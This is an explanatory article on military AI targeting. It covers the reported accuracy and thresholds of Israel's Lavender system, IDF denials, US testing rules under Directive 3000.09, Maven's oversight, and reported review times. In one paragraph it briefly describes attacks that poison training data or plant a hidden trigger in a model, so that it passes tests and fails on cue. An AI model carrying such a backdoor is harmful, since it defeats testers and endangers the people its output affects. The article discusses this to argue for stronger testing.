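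Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians, most of them junior. One of the four, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said this number was the peak. According to the officers, the army had previously limited such lists to a few dozen senior commanders, whom staff investigated individually. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, and there were too many to investigate individually.

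The computer scientist Rainer Rehak, who published a paper on Lavender with the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock in June 2026, calls Lavender's method positive-unlabelled learning. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, he explains that the system starts from a few confirmed militants and measures how closely everyone else resembles them. The trainers have no confirmed civilians to use as examples, because the status of everyone else is unknown. SKYNET had the same basic design.

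This affects what a score can mean. Let *x* stand for everything the system knows about a person. A model that learns to separate known members from everyone else estimates the chance that someone with those features is already known to be a member, and

P(known member | *x*) = *c* × P(member | *x*),

where *c* is the share of all members whom intelligence has already identified. If the known members are a random sample of all members, *c* is the same for everyone and the score at least ranks people properly. If intelligence knows some kinds of member much better than others, *c* varies, and the ranking favours people who resemble the kinds it knows.

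This was probably a problem in Gaza. Officer B. told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, which was why it needed the system. If so, the known examples would have included relatively few of the men the system was supposed to find. Even if the system ranked people well, a rating of 80 would not mean an 80 percent chance of membership unless someone had calibrated the scores against cases where membership was reliably known.

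### What the 90 percent is a percentage of

According to the officers, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found Lavender 90 percent accurate in identifying a person's affiliation with Hamas. The army then authorised officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. The exact size of the sample and the staff's criteria do not appear to be public.

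The 90 percent figure is most likely precision, the share of listed people who belonged on the list, because the staff drew the sample from people the system had selected. It can't be recall, because checking the people on a list doesn't show how many militants the system missed. It also can't be accuracy across Gaza's population of 2.3 million, because 90 percent accuracy would mean 230,000 wrong answers. At most 37,000 of those could be people wrongly listed, since that was the length of the list. The system would have had to miss more than 190,000 militants, and the IDF's own estimate of Hamas's strength is only in the tens of thousands.

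If the figure is precision and holds for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly included, even by the army's own definition. A random sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so the number could be from about 2,400 to 5,000.

That isn't a death toll, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. Abraham's sources also differ on how long the mass strikes on junior men lasted. An officer he calls E. said they took place only in the first week or two, and that the army stopped them mainly to save bombs. The approval to adopt the lists supposedly came about two weeks in. If both dates are right, few such strikes can have followed it. But another officer described the army adding tens of thousands of names to its tracking systems some weeks into the war.

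The 10 percent figure also doesn't cover every way of attacking the wrong person. Officer B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. A sample check can confirm that the phone's registered owner belongs to Hamas without detecting that someone else now carries it. Abraham reports that people in Gaza changed phones constantly during the war, so a check in October would have become less reliable by November.

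The checkers presumably relied on the military's own files, which may have contained some of the same calls and contacts that had raised the person's score. If so, a misleading contact could lead both the program and the checker to the same wrong answer. The result also depends on how doubtful cases were counted. If the staff could not settle 30 cases in a sample of 300, counting them as right rather than wrong would raise the measured accuracy by ten percentage points. Under the legal presumption of civilian status, people in doubtful cases should not count as militants.

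Officer B. thought the system had proved itself, and said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument because angry and exhausted analysts make mistakes too, and a system that is wrong in one case out of ten might do better than they would. To test this, the army would have to give analysts a comparable set of cases without the scores and count their errors, and no such comparison appears to be public.

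Even if the machine made fewer mistakes per name, it could make far more in total. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an essay for +972, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that greater technical precision can create the conditions for many more attacks. If analysts identify 50 people as senior commanders by hand and get a fifth of them wrong, they list ten people wrongly. A list of 37,000 would need an error rate below 0.03 percent to include no more than ten wrong names.

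### What happens when the threshold moves

The calculation of 3,700 assumes that the sample represents the list at its peak, which may not be true. In a lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a machine that rated people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. Officer B. told Abraham that the number of targets changed all the time because the army kept changing the threshold. On days when too few people were rated high enough, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

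Lowering the threshold adds the people with the next-highest scores, who are less likely to be militants if the ranking works at all. As an invented example, suppose the staff took their sample when the list held 20,000 people, 90 percent of them militants. The army then lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 people, 60 percent of them militants. The list now holds 18,000 + 10,200 = 28,200 militants and 8,800 others, so its precision has fallen to 76 percent, although the software is unchanged. Anyone who still uses the 90 percent figure will estimate 3,700 wrong names, less than half the true number. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows which threshold applied to the actual sample or the actual list of 37,000.

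The officers also said that commanders constantly pressed them for more targets. If demand for targets set the threshold, a man with a rating of 70 might become a target from one day to the next without anyone having learned anything new about him. An army can defend a low threshold for a list of people to investigate, since the investigation will remove the mistakes, but a low threshold is much harder to defend when inclusion on the list largely decides whether someone is targeted.

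### Who counted as a Hamas operative

The army could also lengthen the list by broadening its definition of an operative. Officer B. said that it sometimes did this, and that the machine then flagged "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". He thought these people helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers.

A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender told Abraham that part of the problem was the training data. He said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Civil defence workers are rescuers and firefighters, whom the law normally protects as civilians.

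The program learns from these labels that a rescue worker's pattern of calls and movements is a sign of being an operative. It then gives higher ratings to other people with similar patterns, including some who have no connection to Hamas, which puts more civilians on the list. If the people who check the results use the same definition, they mark a listed rescue worker as a correct answer, so the accuracy figure doesn't count some of the listed civilians as errors.

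In an invented sample of 300 listed people, 210 are fighters, 60 are ministry or civil defence staff with no military role, and 30 have no link to Hamas. A checker who accepts any affiliation with Hamas counts 270 names as correct and reports 90 percent accuracy, while one who requires membership of the military wing counts 210 and reports 70 percent. At the same rates, a list of 37,000 people would contain 3,700 wrong names under the first definition and 11,100 under the second.

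It's unclear which definition the Israeli checkers used. Abraham describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas" in one passage, but in another infers that the remaining 10 percent were not members of the military wing. An affiliated civilian would pass only the first test. Woodcock describes the score even more loosely, as a probability of belonging to militant groups or being close to them. The actual parameters are secret, but Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) gives the extreme example of a model that looks for men of fighting age with a connection to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. Such a model could be very accurate at finding these men and still show almost nothing about whether attacking them is lawful.

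### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF rejects most of this. In April 2024 it told +972 and Local Call that its tools merely assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify that every target is lawful. It denied having a kill list. UPI (2024) quoted a spokesman who called the system a "mere database" for cross-checking existing information on operatives. Fortune (2024) reported a broader denial that the IDF used any AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one.

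The IDF gives the fullest version in its own account, first published in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026. It describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and connects several layers of existing intelligence about operatives in Gaza, and says staff regularly update the database and verify its data. According to the IDF, Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack, and an analyst may not identify someone as a target solely because that person is in it. The IDF says an authorised officer must approve the analyst's conclusion, and an operational commander decides on the strike after an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm. It also says such tools make analysis more precise and reduce errors, but it publishes no error rate.

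| Question | Officers quoted by Abraham | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender do? | Rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 | Connects existing intelligence about operatives |
| Is a listed person a target? | In practice yes, for junior men early in the war | No, the listing is never enough by itself |
| Who examines the evidence? | Often nobody, beyond a check that the target was male, which B. said took 20 seconds | A trained analyst, then an authorised officer |
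| How accurate is it? | 90 percent in a sample | No figure |

Despite their dispute, the two accounts agree that Lavender exists, combines several kinds of intelligence about suspected militants, and helps staff decide whom to look at. They also agree that a person is involved between the system's output and a strike. Even the officers said that Lavender was only an auxiliary tool until the army approved the wholesale use of its lists.

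The two accounts of the analysts' role may not directly contradict each other. The IDF mostly describes what its procedures require and permit, while the officers describe what they did during a few weeks of the war. Both could be accurate if the IDF had a rule requiring independent examination and analysts didn't follow it. Records of what analysts opened and read before approving each name would show whether they followed such a rule, but the IDF has not published any.

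The accounts of the software are harder to reconcile. The speaker in the 2023 lecture described a model that ranks people by their resemblance to militants, rather than a database that connects records. Like the IDF, he insisted that people make the decisions. He may have been describing a system other than Lavender, but his account fits poorly with the IDF's denial that it used AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist. The IDF says that Habsora (also known as the Gospel), its tool for buildings and other objects, suggests which ones an analyst should examine, but it mentions no comparable suggestions, scores or thresholds for Lavender.

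What the 90 percent figure means in practice depends largely on which account is right. If an analyst investigates every name from scratch, a list with 10 percent wrong names is a fairly good set of leads, and the analyst should remove most of the 3,700 wrong names. If the analyst only checks that the person is male, nearly every civilian man on the list stays on it.

### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

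*NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham directed with Rachel Szor, revived the argument in September 2026. Its title comes from the Israeli army's acronym for collateral damage. The film presents testimony from 24 alleged whistleblowers, compared with six officers in the 2024 investigation. It is not an independent check on that investigation, because it comes from the same journalist.

Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the IDF denied letting AI select targets. Shapiro (2026) reported in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* that the IDF also said some of the witnesses were not fully qualified to testify on these matters. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* added that trained air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions. Fabian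 (2026), in a Hebrew commentary for Zman Yisrael, called the film's allegations serious but criticised its sourcing and said that it took claims out of context. A witness's qualifications also matter for the 90 percent figure, because an officer who used the lists could know how colleagues treated them but have only second-hand knowledge of how the data science team took its sample.

Other reports concern different tools. The OECD's *US Tech-Enabled AI Errors Lead to Wrongful Killings in Gaza and Lebanon* (2025) mentions faulty translations and the misidentification of high school students. It is weak evidence because it is an AI-generated summary of press investigations, and it gives no error rate. The NZ Herald reports that an internal Israeli audit found faults in some AI systems for processing Arabic. Such faults could affect a person's Lavender score if Lavender used those systems' output,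 but it isn't clear whether it did.

No audit of Lavender's scores appears to be public, and the way the Israeli military reported findings may have made an internal audit difficult. The NZ Herald article cites a former senior military official as saying that reports to the leadership did not indicate whether a finding came from a human analyst or an AI system. Without that information, officials who later discovered that a target had been a civilian could not tell whether to count the error against the analysts or the AI system.

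## Who tests and approves the systems

The Israeli military checked Lavender itself, and outsiders know the result only because officers described it to a journalist. The United States has a more formal process, in which a public directive names the officials who must test and approve certain weapons, and one test office is separate from the organisations that buy and use them. It is doubtful how much of this applies to a system that only recommends targets. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

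### Developmental and operational testing

In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specification, usually under controlled conditions and often with the manufacturer's help. For example, they might score a vision model on labelled images. In operational testing, ordinary military users work with the system in conditions as close to war as the testers can manage. For a targeting platform, testers could have a headquarters staff work a night shift with gaps in the data and an opponent using decoys, and count the wrong target nominations the staff approve.

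The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, divides responsibility for testing weapons that have some autonomy. The armed services run the tests, and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the developmental tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the standards for operational tests and judges whether the weapons under that office's oversight have met them. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issues guidance and advises the Secretary of Defense on how to test AI in weapons.

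According to CSIS, until the spring of 2026 NGA handled Maven's imagery work, including the production of the vision models, while the CDAO paid for the Smart System's licences and managed its text functions. Since NGA was responsible for the models, it presumably also held their test scores.

DOT&E is the most independent of these bodies. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the people who bought weapons to evaluate them, and the director reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense. But the office approves test plans only for the largest acquisition programmes and others placed under its oversight, so it may not review a platform that the military adopts widely through software contracts. The director is also not one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon.

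The Pentagon has also halved the office's staff, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), while machine learning adds to its work. The directive requires the services to test changes made after the first operational test and to watch for changes in the surroundings that call for new tests. A tank needs such tests every few years, whereas developers may retrain a vision model every few weeks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) says that distribution shift degrades performance "unpredictably and without warning". If so, one test before deployment would not be enough.

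### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's strictest rules are for autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. They must verify, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the tests allow for an enemy who fights back. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the separate section on testing.

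A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires the tests for such a weapon, but not senior review.

| Requirement in the directive | Autonomous weapon | Semi-autonomous weapon | Software outside any weapon system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic developmental and operational tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two rounds of senior approval | Yes, with exceptions | No | No |
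| Legal review | Yes | Yes | No |

The directive contains no minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, though the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is supposed to oversee setting them. It requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works and to show that the risk of failure is acceptable.

It is also unclear how testers should count a wrong recommendation. The tests are meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which the Department of Defense defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Suppose a detector labels the baker's truck as military, the analyst agrees, and the commander orders the strike. Under a literal reading of the definition, this engagement was intended, because the commander meant to hit that truck. A sensible tester would call it unintended, because the commander meant to hit a military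 truck and was misled. The directive's definition of failure supports the tester, since it includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. But programme officials who wanted a low failure count could choose the literal reading.

### Whether a recommendation counts as part of a weapon

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. In their view, officials have neglected such software because they assume it leaves human judgement intact. The directive's text supports their reading of its scope well, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems".

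But the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to an operator or prioritise those already selected. Decision-support software performs much the same tasks. The directive therefore covers some recommendations, provided that the software is part of a weapon system, as it is in Patriot's manual mode.

It is harder to say whether the directive covers Maven. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly, as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, people and services needed to use them. A lawyer could argue that Maven is related equipment because people can use it to pick a target, pick an aircraft and order the attack. Another could answer that Maven serves hundreds of different weapons without being part of any of them, and that people also use it for tasks unrelated to strikes.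 The second reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning, but it has an odd result. The directive requires engineers to test a vision model realistically if they install it in a missile, but it may require nothing if they install the same model in Maven, where it draws yellow boxes for an analyst who then sends the missile.

Other policies may fill the gap, and project staff clearly did test Maven's models. The directive would add a duty to test in realistic conditions, but outsiders can't easily tell how the Pentagon interprets it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

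### The order to update the directive

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued in March that a Pentagon memo from January had apparently removed the requirement for human judgement. But the directive seems to have survived that memo, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that NSPM-11 also replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security, and describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The Biden memorandum had called for some testing, but the Brennan Center points out that agencies had broad discretion to waive its safeguards.

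The Pentagon had 90 days for the update. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that such a short deadline raised doubts about whether anyone had analysed the risks. He asked for details of any revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". His first question was how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops, including attacks that result from the recommendations of decision-support systems. The example is shrewd because even a military that worries little about harming foreign civilians has good reason to count errors that kill its own soldiers.

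The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The 90-day period ended in early September, and no revised text appears to be public.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state does its own review and need not publish it. The United States is not bound by the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own rules. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever the military buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

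Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to review decision-support systems as a "means or method of warfare". The argument for this is that a program that ranks targets can affect who dies as much as a missile's guidance does. The argument against is that maps and binoculars also affect who dies, and they don't undergo legal review. One option could be to review only systems whose output commanders rely on for a judgement the law requires of them, such as whether a man is a fighter. This would cover a score for membership of an armed group but not a search tool. But the result would depend on whose description of the system is used. Lavender might be exempt as the IDF describes it, but not as the officers Abraham cites describe it.

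A reviewer would also need to know how people will use the output. A lawyer could approve a detector for telling analysts where to look but reject it as sufficient grounds for an attack. That approval would give little assurance if the unit later dropped the analysts' check, or if developers retrained the model and nobody treated that as a modification.

### The March 2026 memo

On 9 March 2026, in the second week of the war with Iran, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote that the Maven Smart System would become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition program with its own place in the budget. He ordered that its oversight move to the CDAO within 30 days. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* gives the deadline as 8 April and says the oversight is moving from NGA. Feinberg also asked for options to house the system permanently in a future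 office for CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related platform.

Feinberg justified making Maven a program of record by the need for a "data-driven decision advantage". Neither CSIS nor Defense One mentions a test result in connection with the memo. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without a loss of rigour or judgement, but it cites measurements only of speed and staffing. Making a system a program of record changes how it is funded and managed, but does not certify that it works.

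The new status could still lead to better testing, since a formal programme usually has written requirements that testers can test it against, but those requirements may be slow to arrive. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office found in April 2025 that the Pentagon lacked a framework for CJADC2 and had not specified concrete goals or tracked progress towards them.

The transfer also gives the CDAO conflicting roles, because it writes the guidance on testing AI in weapons and now oversees the military's best-known AI targeting platform. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, told an audience in March that Maven's ability to take a target from identification to attack in one system was "revolutionary". In June the office's chief gave a sworn declaration in a lawsuit against the AI company xAI. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that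 in the declaration the chief credited xAI's chatbot Grok with contributing to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, another measure of throughput.

The CDAO now has a stake in Maven's success, and DOT&E exists to correct this kind of conflict. That stake is not evidence that the CDAO would hide a bad result. The office has more AI expertise than most of the Pentagon, and people who run a system often find its faults first.

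### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the judgement of reliability

Suppliers normally have an interest in praising their products, but in early 2026 Anthropic insisted on limits to the use of its model Claude, which provided Maven's language functions. Its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. CSIS reports that, during a renegotiation, the Pentagon demanded that the company drop these restrictions and accept "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the models were not reliable enough to make lethal decisions without people.

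On 27 February Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" wording. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results at first. The June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. It orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

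Anthropic's claim to judge reliability is based on its experience as the developer, which trains the model, tests it for months and sees how it fails for many kinds of customer. A buyer can see much less. The Brennan Center argues that proprietary software is hard for the military to inspect, and cites a 2025 Army warning that a battlefield communications system from Palantir and Anduril was a "black box", a problem the Army has apparently since mitigated. Anthropic's warning is also more credible than most suppliers' statements because the company lost business over it, although a reputation for caution has commercial value.

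The Pentagon's claim rests on responsibility and context. Commanders, unlike a software company, are legally responsible for an attack. The company also can't see the classified data, the other checks in the process or the alternatives. A model that is unreliable by itself may be good enough as one source among several. A government also has reason to worry about a supplier that can withdraw consent during a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, complained that the department had depended on a single AI vendor and promised this would never happen again.

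Both arguments have force, but one concerns whether a use is lawful and the other whether a model can do the job. The two questions overlap, because a commander who knowingly relied on an unfit system could breach the duty to take feasible precautions. Measuring a model's reliability in a military task would require both the developer's knowledge of the model and the military's data. The dispute produced no published test of that kind.

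It also had little effect on decision support. Anthropic's restriction concerned weapons that fire without human involvement, and Claude was already in use in Maven. Its exact role there is contested. Defense One describes it as an add-on that helps people operate the other modules and says it does not directly recommend targets.

Van Roo, in *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, complains that AI companies have published nothing about how their models perform in targeting. He worked on Project Maven from 2018 to 2020 and now runs a defence AI company, so he has both experience in the field and a commercial interest. Without published performance data, he estimates that a language model improves the accuracy of each targeting decision by 5 to 8 percent at best. He labels many of the underlying values as illustrative, so the estimate should not be treated as a measurement.

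His list of missing tests is more useful. On an ordinary database screen, an analyst can see that a field is empty or that someone last checked a building in 2013. A language model may turn the same records into a confidently worded paragraph that hides these problems. Testers could give a model files with known out-of-date entries and count how often it warns the user. They could also compare the quality of the decisions analysts make in the same amount of time with and without the model, and check whether the model's errors follow a pattern, since reviewers may miss mistakes that are all biased in the same direction.

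### What Congress heard and what it may require

The House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from two human rights organisations, two policy institutes and a university. Nobody appeared for the Pentagon or a supplier. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the witnesses' warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI. If they are right, requiring a person to approve each strike doesn't make up for missing tests of the system.

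Several bills from the summer would change how the military tests these systems. Just Security compared the Senate proposals and found that most require testing but give little guidance on what a successful test should show. The broader provisions do not necessarily specify who should do the testing. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the most detailed, would require tests in realistic settings with civilians present, and assessments of how people and machines work together.

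Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill comes closest to setting a pass mark. It would let the Secretary of Defense waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if, among other conditions, their error rate did not exceed that of trained human operators. The military would therefore have to measure the operators' error rate, which it is not currently obliged to do. But "error rate" needs a definition, since it could mean misses, false alarms or both. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill adopted the ban without the waiver, so it presumably omits the comparison too.

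The Senate version would require realistic tests of autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting, and would set up a repository of incidents. The House version would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, which would settle whether the directive covers Maven. The two chambers have to agree on one text, which they usually do in December or January.

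A separate House bill, which Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) described in July, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This would check each target rather than evaluate the system, though a record of how often the two sources disagreed would be useful. As Just Security and Axios describe them, none of these proposals clearly assigns evaluation of the systems to anyone outside the Pentagon.

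### Secret results and cleared testers

The military has a valid reason to keep test results secret. If an enemy learns that a detector fails in snow or mistakes a certain decoy for a launcher, it can move its launchers in snow and buy more of those decoys. Detailed results could also help an opponent manipulate the system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe attacks in which someone corrupts the training data, or tampers with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but fails when a certain trigger appears.

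This argument justifies hiding a list of weaknesses, but it is a much weaker defence of hiding everything else. The Pentagon could disclose who ran a test, how many images or cases it included, whether analysts took part and what counted as an error, and an enemy would gain little. The threat of hidden triggers is, if anything, a reason to have more testers, because a second team with different methods may find what the first missed.

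A system can also stay secret without its owner being the only one who evaluates it. DOT&E's staff can work with classified material, and Maven already had a separate contractor, MORSE, to test its models. An outside team with security clearances could test the whole platform, give the full results to the military and the congressional committees, and publish a short summary. Some tests, such as the one with out-of-date records, could use invented data and need little secrecy.

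Cleared testers have their own weaknesses. They depend on the military for data and access, a contractor may want the next contract, and the Pentagon can cut an office whose reports it dislikes. The public would still have to take part of the testers' work on trust. In a test of a system like Lavender, the scores would be of little use without access to the intelligence behind each name.

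## Where reported review times and target counts come from

Few test results are public, so arguments about human control over these systems often rely on throughput and review time, which is the time a person spends checking one recommendation at one stage of approval. Critics tend to quote review times, and officials throughput. Many of these figures come from one person's recollection or a single line in a study.

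### Twenty seconds per name

The best-known review time is the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer reportedly spent on each person Lavender had marked. Six officers spoke to Abraham, but the figure comes from only one of them, B. The American news site Common Dreams quotes him as saying he would "invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage" and did dozens a day. He was recalling his own habit, and there is no sign that anyone timed him. In *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, Meyer (2024) soon gave a more general version, attributing checks lasting seconds to "the intelligence officers", though he added that Fortune could not verify their accounts.

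B. said he used those 20 seconds to check that the target was a man, apparently by listening to a voice. At first the staff had also checked that the machine had not made a mistake, but later stopped. If the target was male, B. had permission to bomb him, "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

So even on B.'s account, more than 20 seconds passed between Lavender's output and a bomb, because other staff or systems still had to find the man and estimate how many people were with him. These later steps would not have caught a wrong name, just as a collateral damage estimate would not have caught the mistake about the baker's truck. Before the war, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, several people would discuss each target and a legal adviser would sign it off.

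The Israeli military's reply, published in full by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), does not state how long the required examination of each target takes. Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher writing for Opinio Juris, notes that the military did not explicitly deny the reported 20 seconds. He also cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say that lawyers and more senior intelligence officers later examine the machine's proposals in a "target room" and sometimes send them back. RUSI concludes that nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders.

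### 37,000 names at 20 seconds each

Spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list at its peak would take about 206 hours. One person working eight-hour shifts would finish in 26 days, and ten people would finish in three.

This is only the time for B.'s check, and it assumes every name went through that check once. It excludes collecting the intelligence, building the system, and every later approval. It may also exclude time spent on rejected names. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90 names after 20 seconds each and rejects ten after investigating each for ten minutes. The average is 78 seconds per name, but a reviewer asked how long a typical target takes could honestly answer 20 seconds.

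If "dozens" means about 50, B.'s checks took about 17 minutes a day at 20 seconds each. He may have spent the remaining hours locating people or working on other targets. If he had spent a full eight-hour shift on those 50 names, he would have had almost ten minutes for each. The 20 seconds may therefore reflect how little the army asked him to check more than a lack of time.

Another officer defended the practice to Abraham by saying, "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target." A 20-minute review of all 37,000 names would take about 12,300 hours, which 50 analysts could complete in a month without days off. The army might have struggled to find 50 more people with the right training, and suspected militants would have remained free to fight in the meantime. But the review depended on staffing and priorities, and a large army could probably have done it.

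Elliott tries to estimate the time available for legal review from the pace of the bombing. The Israeli Air Force announced it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty at any time and finds it implausible that they could have reviewed targets diligently at that rate. His numbers support this conclusion less strongly than he suggests, since ten lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour would have had almost 17 minutes for each. He also acknowledges that the military had probably validated some targets, such as known rocket launch sites, before the war.

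Cox, a former military lawyer, replied below the article that not every target file needs a lawyer's review, especially in large-scale combat. He had reviewed thousands of files, and said his concerns had several times averted a strike that would undoubtedly have caused civilian casualties. His experience supports Elliott's worry about skipping such reviews, though the two disagree about whether they are always feasible.

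### Eighty targets an hour

The best-known American figure comes from a targeting officer who told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. The figure is his estimate of his own capacity, not a measured average for a unit.

A sign-off is only one step in reviewing a target. Other people may have identified the object before it reached the person signing off, and others may then have to choose a weapon, estimate civilian harm and approve the strike. If four people review each target in turn, and each handles 80 an hour, or one every 45 seconds, the unit still completes 80 targets an hour, but each target gets three minutes of review. Calculating the total review time therefore requires knowing how many steps there are, not just the rate at one of them.

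It is also unclear whether the officer examined targets less carefully with Maven. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that before such technology, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. His percentages are rough, but they suggest how a review could become both faster and better. Suppose the officer used to spend 90 of his 120 seconds finding the right images and 30 seconds judging them. At 80 targets an hour, he has 45 seconds for each. If Maven cuts the search to five seconds, he can spend 40 seconds judging. If it cuts the search only to 30 seconds, he has 15 seconds left to judge.

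A little evidence supports the less careful version. According to GZERO Media (2026), the officer whose repeated "accept" Kraus quoted, possibly the same man, could see little about why the machine had flagged each target. More time would not have helped him much if the screen didn't show him the reasons.

### More than 1,000 targets in a day

Reported target counts come from more senior people than reported review times do, and some are official statistics. But they don't all count the same thing, and some describe a war while others describe an exercise.

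| Claim | Who made it | Compared with | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours | US Central Command (CENTCOM) and General Dan Caine | Nothing | War |
| Fewer than 100 targets a day, then 1,000, then 5,000 | NGA officials | Maven before and after new kinds of AI | Unclear |
| About 20 people match a cell with 2,000 staff | Probasco | A US targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq invasion | Exercise, compared with war |
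| 743 minutes cut to less than one | Brigadier General John Cogbill | The first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in 2020 | Exercises |

The strike count for the first day of the Iran war has the clearest origin. Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) traces it to fact sheets and other statements from US military units. Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated it two days into the war, according to the Department of War's briefing transcript *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*.

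Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets gives 86 seconds per target, but this is not a review time. Caine said the operation resulted from months, and in some cases years, of planning "against this particular target set", and that strikes had neutralised hundreds of "pre-planned targets". Staff could have examined many of those targets long before the strikes began.

CENTCOM counted more than 1,250 targets in the first 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. If this count and the first-day count are both close to the true totals, the second day added only about 250. The drop would fit the explanation that the military began with a long prepared list, although the supply of aircraft and weapons could also explain it. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total at more than 11,000 by 28 March, an average of about 380 a day.

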